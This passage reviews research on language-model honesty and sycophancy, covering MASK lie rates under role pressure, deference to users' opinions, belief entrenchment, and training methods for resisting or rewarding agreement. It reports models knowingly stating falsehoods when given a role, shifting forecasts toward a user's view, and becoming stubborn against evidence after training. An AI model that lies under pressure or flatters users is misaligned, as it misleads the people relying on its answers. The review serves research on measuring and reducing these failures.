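*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with questions of fact. MASK has 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal. Separately, the researchers ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

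A model counts as lying if, under pressure, it clearly states something that contradicts what it believes. Dodging the question or answering without a consistent belief doesn't count. Accuracy is measured separately, by comparing the model's belief with the truth, so a model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 4%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. Another language model classifies the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

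The pressure comes mostly from assigned roles and incentives. For example, the instructions might make the model the minister's spokesperson, and a journalist might ask whether her last bill failed. The role gives the model a reason to answer falsely, but nobody has given it an opinion to weigh. Ren and colleagues also left out prompts that claim new evidence, because those could reasonably change a belief. The remaining prompts therefore justify almost no change in belief, which makes lies easy to identify. But a model that lies as a spokesperson may still give the minister an honest forecast when she asks for one.

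### Bigger models knew more and lied more

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty, measured as the share of examples without a lie, fell (−0.60). The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Accuracy | Honest under pressure | Lied | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 14% | 13% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72% | 22% | 28% | 50% |
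| Grok 2 | 73% | 14% | 63% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 22% | 45% | 34% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82% | 48% | 27% | 26% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the lowest lie rate in the table but also the lowest honesty rate, because it mostly evaded or had no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues removed the cases without a consistent belief, the correlation between computing power and lying weakened but remained. On a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts, the correlation disappeared after the same correction.

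Across the published scores for all 32 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and lying is about 0.55, so more accurate models tended to lie more. But among the 21 models with accuracy above 60%, the correlation is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a group. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from weak models that knew little they could lie about. Among models good enough for the minister to consider, accuracy is a very poor guide to honesty. Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B, for example, are almost equally accurate, yet one lied more than twice as often as the other.

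Developers can also make a model more honest without teaching it new facts. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised Llama 2 7B's honesty score by 12 points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a stronger method, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it writes. The best version of this method raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%.

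### Newer models and system cards

Some newer models score far higher on MASK, though newer models still differ widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45% for most of the models it compares, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises another study based on MASK, in which honesty varied widely even among models of similar size and accuracy, and neither greater capability nor stronger reasoning guaranteed it.

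System cards, the reports developers publish about new models, sometimes let readers compare honesty and accuracy across models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, against about 46% for the best earlier Claude model. Its MASK honesty score was 95.4%, the same as the previous best. Earlier Claude models had therefore reached the same honesty score while knowing much less. This doesn't show that knowledge and honesty are unrelated, because a model already at 95% can't improve much.

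Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but places Sonnet 5 below the more capable Opus and Mythos models on alignment generally. This fits the idea that better models are more candid, but Anthropic trains its models for both capability and candor. Despite the improvement, Sonnet 5 still adopted users' suggestions 78% of the time in Shapira and colleagues' tests.

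Honesty on MASK may not carry over to longer interactions either. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a game of deception. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average model, and the relationship across all 12 was not statistically significant. A model that deceives when a game's rules call for it isn't necessarily dishonest elsewhere. Still, a MASK score, which comes from single questions, is weak evidence of how honest a model will be with the minister over a long conversation.

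### A changed answer or a changed belief

When a model gives in to pressure, it may be saying something it doesn't believe, or the pressure may have changed its belief. MASK provides some evidence that role pressure mainly changes what the model says. After GPT-4o answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure, for example by releasing the model from its role, and asked whether its answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of the cases labelled honest or lying. So GPT-4o could usually still identify the false statement once the pressure was removed.

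A user's opinion may work differently, because the model can take it as information about the answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* tested seven small models by adding wrong user opinions to exam questions. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Like PARROT's main measure, these figures include questions on which a model would have given the same wrong answer without the user's opinion.

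The main text reports that stated expertise had an effect of at most 4.4 points in any model, but the detailed results show a 7.2-point difference for Pythia 6.9B, which agreed with self-described beginners 51.3% of the time and with advanced users 58.5% of the time. The effect was still small compared with the effect of stating an opinion.

Language models process text in a series of layers, and the researchers then looked for the layers where the user's opinion took effect in two of the models. They used the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to estimate which answer the model would favour if processing stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the model showed little preference for any answer in the first ten, with or without the user's opinion. The two cases separated around layers 16 to 19, where the model came to favour the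 correct answer without the opinion and the user's wrong answer with it. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the change came at about layer 22 of 28.

The correct answer appeared late even when the prompt contained no opinion, so late layers may be where these models settle on any answer. When the prompt did contain an opinion, Llama never developed a strong preference for the correct answer that a later layer could override. These results therefore don't establish that the models work out the truth and then suppress it to please the user. The logit lens could also miss knowledge that earlier layers encode in a form the output step can't decode.

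To test whether the late activations caused the agreement, the researchers swapped activations between the two prompts. Replacing Llama's layer 32 activations on the opinion prompt with those from the neutral prompt reduced agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement on the neutral prompt to 47%. The activations therefore influence the answer, but layer 32 is Llama's last layer, so swapping them is close to swapping the answers themselves. The test can't show whether the model's belief had changed earlier.

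When researchers added false articles to Eternis-Forecaster's prompt, the probe readings tended to move with its forecasts, which suggests that text in the prompt can change a model's internal estimate too. If the minister's opinion works the same way, training a model to report its beliefs honestly won't protect her, because 83% may be what it honestly estimates after reading her message. The model would have to learn to treat her confidence as weak evidence. Honesty training would be the right remedy if the internal estimate stayed at 60% while the stated forecast rose.

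### Reasoning that entrenches the first guess

Work on how models revise their own forecasts gives more support to the hope that accuracy and good judgment go together. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) measured whether a model's reasoning tends to reinforce its initial belief. Their measure relies on a consequence of Bayes' rule, which is that a rational forecaster can't expect her next revision to go in a particular direction. If she expected new evidence to raise her forecast from 60% to 70%, she should already have raised it.

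This gives a test that doesn't require knowing any outcomes. For each question, the researchers take the model's belief before and after reasoning and fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

M, the Martingale Score, should be zero for a rational forecaster, apart from chance. If M is positive, high starting beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Suppose M is 0.1, the average starting belief is 50% and the average change is zero. A forecast that starts at 80% rises by 3 percentage points on average, and one that starts at 20% falls by 3.

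He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step on forecasts, 0.086 on papers and 0.103 on the Reddit opinions. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, M was negative in 12 of 18 combinations, but none of the values differed significantly from zero.

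Setups in which M was further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. For step-by-step forecasts, an M of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than that of always answering 50%, and an M of 0.04 to one slightly worse. The link remained when the researchers controlled for the model, subject, instructions and style of reasoning. They describe it as causal for forecasting, but a correlation between setups can't establish that, because confusing questions could cause both entrenched reasoning and poor forecasts. They acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate the link for paper decisions.

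The way belief was measured is another weakness. GPT-4o read each stage of the reasoning and estimated how strongly the model believed the answer. If a model had settled on 80% from the beginning but opened with a cautious paragraph, GPT-4o might read this as a belief that grew from 55% to 80%, which would make M positive without any entrenchment. Random errors in estimating the starting belief push M down instead, because an estimate that is too high at the start makes the later change look too low.

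Entrenchment is the pull of the model's own first view, which is also different from deference to a user, and He and colleagues did not add users' opinions to the prompts. Suppose a model makes a first guess and then adds 10 percentage points whenever the user predicts yes. If every user predicts yes, every forecast rises by the same amount, so the constant in the equation is 0.10 and M is zero. The model would appear to have no entrenchment even though it shifted every forecast toward the user's opinion.

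Whether entrenchment helps or hurts the minister depends on when she speaks. If the model has already settled on 60%, entrenchment will make it harder for her to talk it up to 80%, but will also make it slow to respond to a reliable count of the votes. If she gives her opinion in the first message, the model may start at 80%, and its later reasoning will tend to keep it there. The forecasting results suggest that better forecasters respond more evenly to evidence, but a model could improve in this way and still give her opinion too much weight.

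### Forecasts when nobody has given an opinion

A forecast may be distorted before the minister says anything about what she expects. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. One pair, for example, asked about passing and not passing an exam. The two answers should add up to 100%. The researchers' measure, which they call skew, is

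skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

in percentage points. They interpret a positive skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Fourteen models had positive skews, from 4.2 to 16.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had skews of −5.1 and −7.7.

However, a positive skew is better understood as a tendency to give a high probability to whichever outcome the question names than as optimism. The formula is equivalent to adding the probabilities of success and failure and subtracting 100, so swapping the two doesn't change the result. A wildly optimistic model that gives a hopeless student an 80% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing has a skew of zero. GPT-5.4-mini's skew of 13.1 comes from average answers of about 57% for success and 56% for failure, and Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that this model inflates both.

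That tendency still matters to a user, and assistant training changes it. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat versions developers made from them. The table shows five of the pairs.

| Model | Skew of base version | Skew of chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
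| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Training made Qwen3-14B's two answers consistent, but it had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1 8B. The base versions of the two Llama models in the table gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, so their figures are less certain. The scenarios are invented and never resolve, so these results can't show which of the two answers is wrong, or whether more accurate forecasters have smaller skews.

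Suppose Llama 3.1 8B's excess of 22 points is split evenly between the two answers, and the minister's bill has a 60% chance of passing. The minister asks whether it will pass and gets 71%. An opponent asks whether it will fail and gets 51%, which implies a 49% chance that it will pass. Their estimates differ by 22 points, although neither told the model what they think.

To check whether the models were flattering the user, Cho and Koshiyama also changed "a person is considering" to "you are considering" or "your friend is considering". The skew changed by less than 2 points in the two models they tested, so the models apparently weren't raising their forecasts to encourage whoever owned the plan. But the person in these scenarios never says what they expect to happen, so the check can't rule out deference to a stated opinion. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask both whether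 the bill will pass and whether it will fail, each time with and without the minister's opinion.

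## Training that puts pressure into the prompts

Outcome training on neutral prompts can make a model resist users' opinions only as a side effect. Developers can also train for this resistance directly by putting a confident user into the prompts and rewarding the model for not giving way. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, using a five-part reward that includes a component they call factual correctness.

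### A reward in five parts

The researchers built 800 groups of prompts in maths, physics, political science and general opinion. Each group has one question and two short sets of evidence that point to opposite answers. On whether governments should adopt a universal basic income, for example, one set cites a Finnish pilot in which recipients worked as much as a control group, and the other cites an estimated cost of $3 trillion a year. The model first answers the question with each set of evidence, without pressure. In the pressured versions, the user asserts that a basic income would reduce poverty, speaking as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. The user's opinion is always the same, so it fits one set of evidence and conflicts with the other.

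A small language model then compares each pressured answer with the unpressured answer to the same evidence, and estimates the probability that one implies or contradicts the other. These probabilities feed into the five parts of the reward:

- Pressure resistance is 1 minus the probability that the two answers contradict each other.
- Context fidelity is the probability that the unpressured answer implies the pressured one. A vague answer contradicts nothing, so it scores well on pressure resistance but badly here.
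- Position consistency applies only when the evidence conflicts with the user's opinion. It is the probability that the unpressured answer implies the pressured one, minus the probability that it contradicts it, so the model gains by committing to the side the evidence supports.
- The agreement penalty takes points away for hedging phrases and for answers that follow from the user's opinion.
- Factual correctness applies only in maths and physics, and has the same formula as context fidelity.

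The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user, so a correct answer can lose points for agreeing with her. The other parts of the score still reward that answer, which limits the harm.

The model first went through a warm-up stage, where it learned to reproduce unpressured answers to neutral prompts. It then trained with GRPO on the pressured prompts, using the full reward.

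On new questions, the share of pressured answers that kept the unpressured position rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions, averaged over seven models. The high starting rates left little room for improvement. The scoring also mainly detects changes of side. If a model raised its forecast for the minister's bill from 60% to 80% because she sounded sure, it would probably count as consistent, since both forecasts are above 50%.

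More impressively, the training carried over to a form of pressure it had not included, the wrong suggestions that Sharma and colleagues had added to factual questions. In all five models tested, the rate of giving way fell by 16 or 17 percentage points, for example from 71.5% to 55.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 80.3% to 64.1% in Mistral 7B. All five still gave way more than half the time. On another benchmark, the trained models were no more likely to challenge the premise of a question.

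### What the factual part does without the others

To see what each part contributes, Mohsin and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained Llama 3.1 8B. One of their measures is close to a test of status. It is the average probability that the answer given to the Nobel laureate contradicts the answer given to the student, with the evidence held fixed. With the full reward, this drift was 0.031. Without pressure resistance it was 0.155, and without any one of the other parts it was between 0.034 and 0.048. (Removing the agreement penalty mainly brought back hedging and agreement.)

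Removing the factual correctness part of the reward raised the drift only to 0.040, but the other four parts were still in place, and no run used factual correctness alone. This part doesn't really measure accuracy, because it compares the pressured answer with the model's own unpressured answer, and a model that repeats its own mistake scores well. In maths and physics, the two sets of evidence support opposite positions, which can't both be true, yet the model earns the factual reward for following either one.

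Two other results are more informative about accuracy training alone. The run without pressure resistance kept the other four parts, including the factual one, and the model ended up with a drift of 0.155. Before any training, its drift was 0.030 on factual questions and 0.068 on opinion questions, so the model drifted more after training on those four parts than it had at the start.

Drift had worsened during the warm-up, which used only neutral prompts, rising from 0.030 to 0.143 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.014 to 0.119 in a DeepSeek-R1 model. When the user was a Nobel laureate, Llama kept its position in 80.9% of factual answers, down from 95.3% before the warm-up. The paper's text describes the warm-up as a modest improvement on this measure, but its tables show the opposite.

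This is evidence against the idea that practice on neutral prompts builds resistance, but it is not decisive. The warm-up trained the model to copy answers, while outcome training scores its forecasts, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning disturbs a model's other behaviour less than copying does. Part of the rise may also come from style, because the copied answers state a position in the first sentence, and two definite answers can contradict each other more plainly than two vague ones.

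### Copying the neutral answer

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method, without a reward, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They had each model answer ordinary multiple-choice questions, then added a line in which the user preferred a wrong option, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. In a second version, they trained the model's internal activations instead of its words. For the text shared by the ends of both prompts, the activations with the user's line had to match those without it.

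The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer on MMLU exam questions, which were not in the training data.

| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

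Training on answers changed accuracy on neutral questions by between −1.2 and +1.8 points, so the models became more resistant with little or no loss of accuracy. But the source of the answers mattered a lot, and Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when the researchers trained it on old answers from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, in this case the neutral answer over the pressured one. This backfired on Gemini, which avoided the user's wrong answer only 73.0% of the time.

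Consistency training would directly transfer a model's forecasting accuracy on neutral prompts to opinion prompts. Suppose outcome training has taught a model to give the minister's bill a well-founded 60% when nobody states a view. Consistency training then uses that 60% as the target for the prompt in which she says she is sure. If it succeeds completely, the opinion shift is zero and the Brier score is the same on opinion prompts as on neutral ones. Consistency training needs no outcomes, so a developer could run it on questions that haven't resolved yet. It also copies the neutral forecast's mistakes, because it adds no knowledge.

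The same target also removes warranted shifts. In the earlier invented example, ministers' declarations about their own bills justified moving from 30% to 56%. A model trained to give 30% with or without the declaration has an expected Brier score about 0.07 worse on those questions, nearly three times the improvement Turtel, Franklin and colleagues got from outcome training. The same training would be right for a court ruling about which the minister has no special knowledge. Consistency training treats the bill and the ruling alike because it defines everything in the added line as irrelevant.

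The users in the training data also always preferred a wrong option, so training on an outcome score would teach the model to avoid whatever the user suggests. The consistency target would have a weaker effect, because it sometimes matches the user's choice when the model's own answer is wrong. But this rarely happens with an accurate model, so it may still learn some of this habit. Irpan and colleagues measured resistance only with wrong suggestions, and a model that always rejected the user's suggestion would do very well on that test.

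### Rewarding agreement instead

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* tested the reverse, rewarding agreement. Qwen3-8B received 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and received 0.2 for doing neither, with a bonus for confident words such as "definitely". After this training, its expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 exam questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model (p = 0.38) and 0.099 for a control model fine-tuned on correct trivia answers.

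The results are too imprecise to establish that calibration and sycophancy are independent. The 95% interval for each model's ECE is about 0.05 wide, so the data are consistent with a real increase of 0.03 or a small decrease. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.006 would take an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 questions, according to the paper.

The paper also does not report testing whether the model had become sycophantic. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. If every answer that GRPO compares for a prompt corrects the user, GRPO has no agreeing answer to reinforce. The training may therefore have changed the model's behaviour very little, and if so, the stable ECE is not evidence of how sycophancy affects calibration.

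Even a highly sycophantic model could have passed the test, because the questions contained no user opinions. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on neutral prompts, with an ECE of zero, but raises every 60% forecast to 83% when a user with no special knowledge predicts yes. On the prompts with opinions, events that it gives 83% happen 60% of the time, so its ECE there is 0.23.

The result doesn't support the word "collapse" in the title either. The author uses it for a state they think the trend points toward, but the trend is indistinguishable from noise. When the author rescaled each model's probabilities using 200 of the questions, the ECE on the remaining 800 fell to 0.042 for the model rewarded for agreement and 0.060 for the original. If the reward did distort the model's confidence, this simple rescaling removed most of the distortion.

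### Resistance and stubbornness

The main objection to training against pressure is that the model may learn to disregard whatever users tell it. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, say that earlier remedies often led models to reject users' correct statements and defend wrong answers. Such a model would not be swayed by the minister's confidence, but it would also ignore her count of the votes.

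Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested for this in four open models. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked if the model was sure. When its first answer was wrong, the user supplied a note with evidence for the right one. The researchers then trained each model with DPO, either only on keeping its answer under pressure or on a mixture that also taught it to accept evidence. The table gives the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points.

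| Questions | Gives way, pressure training only | Accepts evidence, pressure training only | Gives way, mixed training | Accepts evidence, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On obscure facts, pressure training made the model both firmer and more willing to accept evidence, so the training doesn't have to make a model stubborn. On fact-checking, it nearly eliminated the model's willingness to change a wrong answer, which had been about 80% on other questions from the same set. Fact-checking is the closest of the four to a yes-or-no forecast, because the answer is a verdict on a claim, so the minister's office has reason to take that result seriously.

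Pressure training made models give way less in 12 of 16 cases, covering four models and four sets of questions. In nine of those 12, the model also accepted less evidence in at least one of two wordings, though in three of the nine the drop was no more than 3 points. The other four cases were all Qwen3-8B, which was the most resistant model before training and gave way more afterward.

Ma and colleagues suggest that giving way to pressure and accepting evidence depend on many of the same neurons. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to giving way on the misconception questions were also among the 50 that contributed most to accepting evidence. Shapira and colleagues used a different method and found a smaller overlap. Either way, a developer who suppresses one behaviour can easily suppress the other.

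Mixing the two kinds of training data helps. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that training only for resistance destroyed models' ability to accept right answers, while training in both directions gave the best overall accuracy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) similarly pairs each trivia question once with a user who has the wrong answer and once with a user who has the right one, so that the model can't succeed by always disagreeing. But in 7 of the 16 cases in Ma and colleagues' experiments, mixing the data did not improve both behaviours. In one of these cases, Llama accepted more evidence on maths problems but also gave way to pressure more often.

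The five-part reward has a version of this safeguard, because the model must change its answer when the evidence changes. After training, Llama 3.1 8B kept the position supported by the evidence in 95.8% of opinion prompts where the user contradicted it, up from 89.7%, which suggests that it was still using the evidence. The paper's separate score for faithfulness to the evidence is harder to trust. A high score is good according to the main text, but a sign that the model ignores the evidence according to an appendix. In a check with invented answers, a model that always agreed with the user scored highest. The evidence in these prompts is also presented as background material, never as coming from the user. Ma and colleagues found that untrained models already accepted the same note less often when the user presented it as her own view, by 7 to 15 points on average. A model could therefore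 pass this test and still undervalue the minister's vote count.

Another reply is that the conflict partly reflects how researchers test. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small models exam questions and then challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens before its final answer, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. If a is the accuracy before the challenge, c the rate of correction and k the rate of abandoning right answers, then

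change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

From an initial accuracy of 66%, the longer replies raised accuracy by 5.7 points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). The short replies lowered it by 1.3 points, which could be chance.

Correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones also seemed more separate inside the models when they could reason at length. With short replies, a classifier trained to detect which wrong answers a model would correct also helped predict which right answers it would abandon. With long replies, adding the classifier to the model's initial confidence did not improve that prediction. In a test without reasoning, Lee altered Qwen3-4B's activations to stop it from abandoning right answers, and its rate of correcting wrong ones fell from 13.8% to 1.5%.

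However, the first answers came without any written reasoning, so the gain in accuracy may come mostly from the chance to reason rather than from the challenge. Lee also didn't train the models against pressure, and such training might still make them stubborn even when they can reason. A developer could test this by letting the model reason at full length and then challenging it twice, once with the minister's confidence alone and once with her count of the votes.
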